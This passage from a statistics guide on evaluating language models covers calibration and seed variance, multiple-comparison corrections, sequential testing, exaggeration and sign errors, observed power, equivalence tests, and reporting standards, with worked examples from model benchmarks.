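Singh tested this in 2026 with GPTQ and AWQ, two methods of quantizing a model to 4 bits. Both use a small sample of text, called calibration data, to decide how to round the weights. For each of four models, Singh drew five calibration samples from the same collection of web text, gave both methods the same samples, and compared the resulting models on MMLU and GSM8K. In five of the eight combinations of model and test, GPTQ won with some samples and AWQ won with others. In seven, the accuracy of at least one method varied across the five samples by at least as much as the average gap between the methods.

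The effect is clearest on MMLU, where the standard deviation between calibration samples was 1.6 to 5.9 times the standard error from the choice of questions. Three of the five reversals happened on GSM8K, where Singh used 1,000 problems and most of the gaps were too small to measure reliably, so a reversal there may only mean that the two methods are about equally good. Averages over all five samples were more stable, and in six of the eight combinations the winner rarely changed when Singh resampled both the items and the calibration samples.

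Full training runs vary too, and recent studies find very different amounts:

- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with only the random seed changed. The variance between runs was roughly twice the variance from sampling the test items. Taken at face value, this means that a test which ignores training variation would find a significant difference between two runs of the same recipe about a quarter of the time.
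- *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can improve a small language model, reports standard deviations over three seeds that are mostly between 1 and 3 points. The largest were 5.6 on mathematics and 6.9 on programming.
- *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters from eight seeds. Accuracy varied widely on most tests, even when the order of the training data was the same, but it was fairly stable on HellaSwag.
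- *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained language models on artificial data first. The average gain on ordinary tasks was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points in three runs, while the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.
- *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) studied a similar technique in several languages and found that some of three identical runs showed a gain and others a loss.

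Part of any such spread is noise from the test items. Two runs with equal true accuracy that disagree on 10 percent of 500 items will show a standard deviation of about 1 point between them. Wang compared pairs of training seeds and found more significant differences than chance would produce on one question-answering test, but fewer on HellaSwag. The variation is therefore worth measuring on the test in question.

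If τ is the standard deviation of true accuracy between runs, a comparison of one run of each method has the squared standard error

$$2\tau^2 + \frac{d}{n}$$

Suppose τ is 1 point, d is 10 percent and n is 2,000. The items alone give a standard error of 0.7 points, and variation between training runs raises it to 1.6. McNemar's test would then find a significant difference between two runs of the same method 38 percent of the time. The two trained models really do differ, but concluding that their methods differ would be a false alarm. Adding items barely helps, because the MDE for the methods can't fall below 4 points with one run of each. Detecting a 2-point difference between methods takes about five or six runs of each, even on an unlimited test set.

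This correction matters only for claims about a method. If repeated training runs are too expensive, as they are for the largest models, a paper should limit its claim to the models it tested.

### Many comparisons

Forty independent tests at the 0.05 level would have an 87 percent chance of at least one false alarm if the two models in every pair were equally accurate. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of comparisons, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5 percent or less, even if the comparisons are not independent.

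For 40 comparisons, each test must reach a p-value of 0.00125, which raises the threshold for z from 1.96 to 3.23. The required test-set size for 80 percent power then grows by

$$\frac{(3.23+0.84)^2}{(1.96+0.84)^2} = 2.11$$

The cost rises slowly with the number of comparisons:

| Comparisons | Significance level for each | Required size multiplied by | MDE multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
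| 10 | 0.005 | 1.70 | 1.30 |
| 40 | 0.00125 | 2.11 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 2.38 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 3.06 | 1.75 |

Applying the factor of 2.11 to the 40 comparisons between smaller open models raises Kotawala's count of unresolved gaps from 11 to 14. On MMLU-Pro, the count stays at four if only the nine comparisons between neighbouring models are included. For all 45 possible comparisons among the ten models, the factor is 2.14. Kotawala notes that the same four pairs remain unresolved, but a fifth pair becomes unresolved too, because distinguishing Reflection-70B from Arcee-Blitz would take about 12,400 questions.

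Holm's method gives the same protection as plain Bonferroni with more power, so it is the better choice for the analysis. It compares the smallest p-value with α divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest with α divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Bonferroni's factor is still convenient for planning because Holm's method never needs more items.

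*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) applied Holm's method to the 36 pairwise comparisons of nine models' MMLU scores. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not significant. The smallest of those three p-values was about 0.02 before correction, above the required 0.05/3 (about 0.017). Holm's method stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold, so the other two gaps were not significant either.

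However, Chandrahas had only overall accuracies and so had to use an unpaired test, which makes three an upper limit. If the correlation between the models' marks were 0.5, the three uncorrected p-values would be about 0.002 or less, and all three gaps would pass the corrected threshold. The missing item-level data probably matter more than the correction.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences declared significant, so it suits a screening stage where a few mistakes are acceptable and someone will retest the selected differences. In Kotawala's 40 comparisons, all the significant gaps above 5 points remained significant under this method.

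The comparisons to correct for depend on the claims being made. A team that compares its current model with one candidate, chosen in advance, needs no correction, however many other models have answered the same test. If the team tests ten candidates and reports only the best, it has still made ten comparisons. If it publishes a table so that readers can compare any pair, it should correct for every pair. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (2026), an audit of five language models on 100 orthodontics questions, first tested whether any of the models differed using Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to more than two models. It then compared pairs using McNemar's test with Holm's correction.

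### Looking at the results before the end

An evaluator may want to stop early if one model is clearly ahead. Testing at the 0.05 level after each fifth of the items, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the false-alarm rate to 14 percent, and testing more often raises it further.

An evaluator who plans a few looks at the results in advance can correct for them with a modestly larger test set. With five equally spaced looks, a z threshold of 2.41 at each one keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5 percent and requires a maximum test set about 23 percent larger. Medical trials have long used such group-sequential designs, and *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) draws on them for model evaluation.

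Some tests remain valid when the results are checked after every item. *PACE* (2026) uses one to decide whether an AI agent should keep a modification of itself. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and, on each discordant item, bets a fixed fraction of its current wealth that the new version will win. If the versions are equally good, the bets are fair, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The agent can accept the change as soon as the wealth reaches 20, without fixing the number of items in advance. If each bet is half the current wealth, eight straight wins from the start are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6.

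Allowing unlimited looks at the results requires a larger test set when the models are close. Kotawala used a similar test that averages over many possible win rates, and found that it increases N* by a factor of 2.15 on MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions. In simulations, the average number of items before stopping was 1.84 to 2.32 times the fixed N*. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten evaluations, also warns that close models may need almost the full benchmark. Early stopping saves the most items when the true difference is much larger than the one planned for.

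By this standard, Kotawala counts five of the nine MMLU-Pro pairs as unresolved. The extra one is again Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz, with an exact p-value of 0.00006. Kotawala writes that the data for this pair fail to cross the stricter threshold, but that seems to be a mistake. Reflection-70B won 1,680 discordant questions and lost 1,454, and with these counts Kotawala's formula gives a wealth of about 79, well above the threshold of 20. The pair fails only the requirement for 80 percent power.

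Continuous monitoring is also a poor description of a leaderboard, because new models keep arriving but the number of questions doesn't depend on the results. Each new model adds comparisons, so the appropriate correction is for multiple comparisons. A test that allows repeated checks as data arrive is useful when the number of items does depend on the results, for example when each item is an expensive task for an agent.

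### Combining the corrections

The factors for groups and for many comparisons multiply. Suppose a team wants to detect a 2-point difference at 10 percent disagreement, using questions that come in passages of five with a design effect of 1.8, and will compare ten pairs of models. It needs 1,960 × 1.8 × 1.70, or about 6,000 questions from 1,200 passages. Five planned looks would raise the maximum by about a fifth. Collecting several answers per question would lower these numbers, but the team should then re-estimate the design effect from the averaged marks, because averaging out the randomness of individual answers makes the remaining differences within a passage more strongly correlated.

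## Reading the result: significant, not significant, or equivalent

Power still matters when you interpret the result. A significant difference on a small test set is probably larger than the true difference, and a non-significant one may only mean that the test set was too small to detect a real difference.

### Significant differences from small test sets

In the earlier example of a 2-point difference and 10 percent disagreement, a test on 500 items reaches significance only when chance makes the observed gap at least 40 percent larger than the true gap. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, describe this problem with two quantities. The exaggeration factor, or Type M error (M for magnitude), is the average ratio of the observed to the true difference among significant results. The Type S error rate (S for sign) is the share of significant results that point in the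 wrong direction, here favoring the less accurate model.

The simulation described earlier for estimating power gives both quantities if it keeps every significant run, including those that favor the worse model. The exaggeration factor is the average size of the observed gap in those runs divided by the assumed Δ, and the sign error rate is the fraction of those runs in which the gap has the wrong sign. Card and colleagues found an exaggeration factor of 1.9 for this example with 500 items, so the average significant gap would be close to 4 points. With 2,000 items, the factor was 1.1.

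A formula gives nearly the same answer when sign errors are rare. If μ is the true difference divided by its standard error, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve, then

$$\text{exaggeration factor} \approx 1 + \frac{\phi(1.96-\mu)}{\mu \times \text{power}}$$

The table applies the normal approximation to 500 items and 10 percent disagreement, with sign errors included. (It gives 1.8 for the 2-point case because it describes the asymptotic test. The exact test requires a slightly larger gap, which accounts for the 1.9.)

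| True difference | Power | Average significant gap | Exaggeration factor | Sign errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 81% | 4.5 points | 1.1 | almost none |
| 2 points | 29% | 3.7 points | 1.8 | 0.1% |
| 1 point | 11% | 3.4 points | 3.4 | 3.5% |
| 0.5 points | 6% | 3.4 points | 6.7 | 16% |

On such a test set, the average significant gap is between 3.4 and 3.7 points whether the true difference is half a point or 2 points, so the size of a significant gap is a very poor guide to the size of a small true difference. Gelman and Carlin find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below 50 percent, and sign errors when it is below 10 percent. Most comparisons between models will have power between these two levels, where the direction of a significant gap is reliable but its size is exaggerated.

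Both quantities depend on an assumed true difference, and Gelman and Carlin insist that this assumed value come from outside the data. One of their examples is a survey of 2,972 people in which 56 percent of the first-born children of the most attractive parents were girls, compared with 48 percent for other parents. The 8-point difference had a p-value of 0.015. Earlier research on sex ratios suggested that any true difference was well under 1 point. If it were 0.3 points, a significant estimate would have the wrong sign about 40 percent of the time and would be 25 times too large on average.

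For two models, the outside evidence could be the gains that similar changes produced on larger test sets. The smallest difference that matters is the right Δ for planning but not here, because a 5-point gain may be the smallest that would justify a switch even if a gain that large is unlikely. The observed gap shouldn't be used either, because if it is exaggerated, it makes a small test set look nearly large enough.

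Some statisticians doubt that these quantities are needed. Lakens (2025), in the blog post *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, calls the idea of a sign error incoherent and prefers to teach researchers about the critical effect size, the smallest observed effect that could have been significant. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, which Lakens wrote with colleagues, recommends testing against a minimum effect instead of exactly zero. Gelman replied beneath the post that he still recommends using both quantities regularly, although he rarely needs them himself because he rarely selects results by their significance.

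The critical gap, 1.96 × √(b + c)/n, gives most of the warning that the exaggeration factor would, and it doesn't require a guess about the true difference. If the gap is larger than any gain the evaluator would have believed beforehand, a significant result almost certainly exaggerates the true difference. The exaggeration factor is worth calculating when there is a credible estimate of the true difference, for example to plan a repeat.

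### Power computed from the observed difference

Some software reports "observed power", which is the power the test would have if the true difference were exactly the observed one. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, show that this number adds nothing to the p-value. For McNemar's test, with z = (b − c)/√(b + c), it is approximately

$$\text{observed power} = \Phi(|z|-1.96) + \Phi(-|z|-1.96)$$

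Observed power depends only on z, which also determines the p-value. A result exactly at p = 0.05 has |z| = 1.96, so its observed power is Φ(0), or 50 percent, whatever the test set. A non-significant result always has observed power below 50 percent. Writing that "the difference was not significant, but power was only 38 percent" therefore gives the same information as reporting p = 0.10.

Hoenig and Heisey point out that, of two non-significant results, the one with higher observed power has the smaller p-value, so it is stronger evidence that a difference exists. Advocates of observed power had argued the opposite, that a non-significant result with high observed power is good evidence of no difference.

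They raise the same objection to using a minimum detectable effect (MDE) to interpret a result. Suppose a new model leads by 16 items out of 1,000 in each of two comparisons:

| | Discordant split | p-value | MDE | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison A | 58 to 42 | 0.11 | 2.8 points | −0.4 to 3.6 points |
| Comparison B | 208 to 192 | 0.42 | 5.6 points | −2.3 to 5.5 points |

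Once the classifiers' answers are in, the confidence interval is the right guide to what the true difference could be. The MDE describes what a test set could detect before anyone sees the answers, so a nonsignificant result doesn't show that the true difference is below the MDE. In comparison A, the MDE is 2.8 points, but the interval extends to 3.6 points. A true difference of 3.4 points would have been significant 93 percent of the time, yet it is still consistent with these data.

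### The resolution ratio

Kotawala proposes that leaderboards publish a resolution ratio, q = N/N*, which is the size of the test set divided by the size needed to detect the observed gap. An unresolved gap is one with q below 1. Like observed power, q depends only on z:

$$q = \frac{z^2}{(1.96+0.84)^2} = \frac{z^2}{7.85}$$

The p-value, observed power and q are therefore three versions of one number.

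| p-value | Observed power | q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 0.06 |
| 0.20 | 25% | 0.21 |
| 0.10 | 38% | 0.34 |
| 0.05 | 50% | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 73% | 0.85 |
| 0.005 | 80% | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 91% | 1.38 |

Kotawala's main example is the earlier HellaSwag comparison of gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, where a 0.46-point gap on 10,042 items has an asymptotic p-value of 0.049. The discordant items split 295 to 249, and N* is about twice the size of the test set, so q is about one half. Because q depends only on the p-value, any comparison with a p-value of 0.049 would have the same q, regardless of test set size.

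Kotawala cites Hoenig and Heisey but defends q, arguing that it describes the benchmark. For Kotawala, the purpose is to find how many items a gap of the observed size would require, not to argue that a ranking is true or false.

The defence is only partly convincing, because a description of the benchmark shouldn't depend so heavily on luck. If gemma-7B's true lead were exactly 0.46 points, repeating the comparison on fresh sets of 10,042 items would give values of q from about 0 to 2 in 95 percent of cases. Kotawala's bootstrap shows the same instability. For three of the seven closest pairs of smaller open models, the interval for N* includes the actual size of the test set, so either verdict is possible. The MDE for the HellaSwag pair, by contrast, would barely change from one set to the next.

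The defence does hold if the evaluator chooses the difference to detect in advance. These two models disagree on 5.4 percent of items, and at that rate detecting a 1-point difference takes about 4,240 items. HellaSwag has 2.4 times that many. This ratio doesn't depend on which model won, so it describes the benchmark.

Using q to summarize many comparisons is also reasonable, as in Kotawala's count of 11 unresolved gaps out of 40. Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) similarly defends other uses of observed power while agreeing that it is often uninformative for a single test. But a leaderboard can set a stricter standard than 0.05 by requiring a p-value of at most 0.005, which amounts to requiring a q of at least 1.

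### What a non-significant result leaves open

Two models can fail to differ significantly because they are equally accurate or because the test set is too small, and the p-value alone can't show which. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) compared systems that choose a medical specialty from a patient's description, using 546 test items. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that needs much less compute, differed from a fine-tuned transformer by 1.28 points in accuracy, which was not significant (adjusted p = 0.470). The paper calls the support vector machine a "statistically defensible" alternative, which readers could easily mistake for evidence that the two models are equally accurate.

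A gap of 1.28 points is seven items. With the exact test, a p-value of 0.470 then implies a split of 38 to 31. The confidence interval for the difference shows what the data allow. Its standard error and 95 percent limits are

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}, \qquad \frac{b-c}{n} \pm 1.96\,\text{SE}$$

Here the standard error is 1.5 points and the interval runs from −1.7 to 4.3 points, so the transformer could be more than 4 points better. The cheaper model may still be the right choice if a loss of 4 points is tolerable at that price, but the non-significant test doesn't establish that the loss is small.

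The interval is unreliable when there are few discordant items. It excludes zero for Sethi's split of 4 to 0 on 60 tasks, as the bootstrap interval did. If two models agreed on all 60 tasks, the formula would give an interval of zero width, as if they were certainly equally accurate. But models that disagree on 4.9 percent of tasks would agree on all 60 about one time in 20, so the true difference could be almost 5 points.

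Many published comparisons show neither a significant difference nor equivalence. Singh classified the comparisons in the atlas of compressed models described earlier, using an equivalence margin of 2 points. In the older part, 26.5 percent of the 1,398 comparisons showed a significant difference, 4.9 percent showed equivalence, and 69 percent showed neither. In the newer part, 78 percent of the 309 comparisons showed neither.

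### Testing for equivalence

To show that two models are about equally accurate, an evaluator has to reverse the burden of proof. The null hypothesis becomes that the true difference is at least m, the equivalence margin, in one direction or the other. The margin is the largest difference that the evaluator is prepared to call negligible. The standard method, which Hoenig and Heisey credit to Schuirmann's 1987 paper, consists of two one-sided tests:

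$$\frac{(b-c)/n + m}{\text{SE}} \ge 1.645 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{m-(b-c)/n}{\text{SE}} \ge 1.645$$

The left-hand test rejects the possibility that the new model is worse by m or more, and the right-hand test rejects the possibility that it is better by m or more. We declare the models equivalent within the margin if both tests reject. With each test at the 0.05 significance level, this is the same as checking that the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m. The chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most about 5 percent, because the true difference can't be beyond both limits at once.

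An equivalence test and McNemar's test have different null hypotheses, so all four combinations of results can occur. The table uses pairs from Kotawala's data and a margin of 1 point, chosen here for illustration.

| Pair and test set | Gap (points) | McNemar p-value | 90% interval (points) | Significantly different? | Equivalent within 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection-70B, Arcee-Blitz (MMLU-Pro) | 1.88 | 0.00005 | 1.1 to 2.6 | Yes | No |
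| gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B (HellaSwag) | 0.46 | 0.049 | 0.1 to 0.8 | Barely | Yes |
| Arcee-Blitz, Homer-Qwen2.5-72B (MMLU-Pro) | 0.08 | 0.85 | −0.7 to 0.8 | No | Yes |
| gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B (ARC-Challenge) | 1.88 | 0.10 | 0.0 to 3.7 | No | No |

The HellaSwag pair is now easy to classify. Gemma-7B may be slightly better, but the difference is less than a point either way. Kotawala's analysis leaves the comparison of Arcee-Blitz and Homer-Qwen2.5-72B unresolved, since detecting their observed gap would take 2.7 million questions. But the 12,032 existing questions are enough to show that their accuracies on this kind of question are within a point of each other. Only the ARC-Challenge comparison is inconclusive.

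Equivalent accuracy still doesn't mean interchangeable answers, since Arcee-Blitz and Homer-Qwen2.5-72B disagree on 24 percent of the questions.

A non-significant result with high power can't replace an equivalence test. Hoenig and Heisey note that a rule accepting equivalence on that basis requires a smaller observed difference as the estimate becomes more precise, because even tiny differences are significant in a precise test. The HellaSwag pair, with a p-value of 0.049, would fail this rule, and the same gap on a smaller test set would pass more easily.

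The evaluator must choose the margin before seeing the results, since a wide enough margin makes any two models equivalent. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of language models as mathematics tutors, compared every pair among several tutoring conditions, with 530 dialogues in each. Only 3 of the 15 comparisons showed equivalence within 5 points, and all 15 did within 10 points. (Its test treats the conditions as independent samples, although each covers the same five models and 106 scenarios. A paired test might have found more equivalent pairs at 5 points.)

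Without a margin fixed in advance, researchers can still report the smallest margin that the data would support, which is 0.84 points for the HellaSwag pair. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports such figures as "exclusion bounds", meaning that the data rule out effects of at least that size. It does not call them declarations of equivalence, because nobody decided beforehand that a smaller effect would be negligible. It describes a result as inconclusive when the bound is too wide to be useful.

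### An audit of equivalence claims

Developers of compressed language models often claim equivalence by describing the loss of accuracy as "negligible". Singh audited 16 such claims from method papers, model cards and vendors' documentation, after excluding a 17th because the quotation did not appear in its source.

None of the 16 stated a margin in advance. Ten gave no number, and six gave one that the developers measured afterwards, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model recovered. None released item-level results for the tasks in its claim, so outsiders couldn't run a paired test. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false, and thinks several are very probably correct.

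To check whether the evaluations were large enough, Singh had to supply a margin, and used 2 points. Only 11 sources reported enough information for the calculation, and one of them, the paper that introduced the GPTQ compression method, had too few test items. An earlier version of the analysis flagged four claims because it used each source's own reported loss as the margin. Singh withdrew that version because a measured result isn't a standard set in advance.

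One case from Singh's comparison of GPTQ and AWQ shows why a small accuracy gap is weak evidence. On 1,000 GSM8K problems, the two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B differed in accuracy by 0.58 percentage points, averaged over the five calibration samples. But they disagreed on 17.66 percent of the problems: only GPTQ was right on 9.12 percent, and only AWQ was right on 8.54 percent. The disagreement was 30 times the gap, the highest ratio among eight such comparisons, which had a median of about 13.

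With that much disagreement, the standard error on 1,000 items is 1.33 points, and the 90 percent interval extends 2.2 points on each side of the observed gap. A single comparison on 1,000 items couldn't show equivalence within 2 points even if the two versions scored exactly the same. Showing equivalence would take at least 1,200 items.

### How many items an equivalence test needs

Singh calculates the required number of items, assuming that the true difference is zero, as

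$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,d}{m^2}$$

For 17.66 percent disagreement and a margin of 2 points, this gives 2,730 items. That size gives about 60 percent power, not the 80 percent Singh states.

The mistake is in the 0.842, the value for a single test with 80 percent power. If the true difference is zero, the observed gap can be too far from zero in either direction, and equivalence requires both one-sided tests to reject, as *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* sets out. The power at a true difference of zero is therefore

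$$\text{power} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(m\sqrt{n/d}-1.645\right)-1$$

With 2,730 items, each test has a 20 percent chance of failing. They can't both fail at this size, so the chance that one of them does is 40 percent. For 80 percent power, each test may fail only 10 percent of the time, which requires a value of 1.282 instead of 0.842. The formula becomes

$$n = \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,d}{m^2} = 8.56\,\frac{d}{m^2}$$

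and the example needs about 3,780 items. Singh's appendix justifies using the one-sided value of 1.645 for the significance level, which is correct, but makes no adjustment to the other value for the second test.

The same correction raises every entry in Singh's planning tables by 39 percent. The table below uses the median disagreement in the atlas for three test sets and for all 1,707 comparisons together.

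| Test set | Median disagreement | 2-point margin, as published | 2-point margin, 80% power | 1-point margin, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 | 11,990 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 | 6,560 |
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 | 4,150 |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 | 10,280 |

The correction changes the conclusion for GSM8K, whose 1,319 test problems are enough by the published figure but give only about 67 percent power. The GPTQ paper falls further short than Singh reported, because it has 1,838 items and needs about 2,780 instead of 2,010. The other ten assessable claims would still pass, because their evaluations could detect differences of half the margin or less.

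The correction also means that showing equivalence within a margin takes about 9 percent more items than detecting a difference of the same size (8.56 × d/m² versus 7.85 × d/Δ²), whereas Singh warns that detection takes more. A test set that can detect a 2-point difference with 80 percent power is therefore nearly large enough to show equivalence within 2 points, if the models are equally accurate.

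If the classifiers' true accuracies differ, the required test set grows steeply. Singh points out that the test then has to resolve the smaller distance between the true difference and the margin. In the example with 17.66 percent disagreement, a true difference of 1 point raises the requirement for a 2-point margin to about 10,900 items. Only one of the two one-sided tests is then likely to fail, so 0.842 is the right value. A planner who expects a small real difference should use the larger test set or choose a wider margin.

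### What to report

Kotawala and Singh each propose a reporting standard for such comparisons. Both standards include the paired test, the test set size and the release of item-level results. The list below is shorter than Kotawala's and leaves out q, which a reader can calculate from the counts. The example uses the team from earlier that would replace Llama-3-8B if another model were 2 points better on ARC-Challenge. The candidate is gemma-7B.

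| Report | Example |
|---|---|
| Number of items, n | 1,172 |
| Discordant counts, b and c | 100 and 78 |
| Difference with its 95% interval | 1.9 points (−0.4 to 4.1) |
| Version of the test and its p-value | Exact conditional test, two-sided, p = 0.115 |
| Δ and d assumed in planning | 2 points and 15%, which gave about 42% power |
| Equivalence margin, if claiming equivalence | None declared, so no claim of equivalence |
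| Item-level results | Right-or-wrong marks for both models, released with the report |

The first two rows are enough to recompute the p-value, the interval and an equivalence test at any margin, provided the items are independent. If the items come in groups, or if someone wants to compare either model with a third one, the item-level results are needed. Singh notes that these take up a few megabytes for a typical benchmark. Outsiders can't reconstruct them if the developer doesn't release them, whereas an evaluator can always add items to a test set that was too small.
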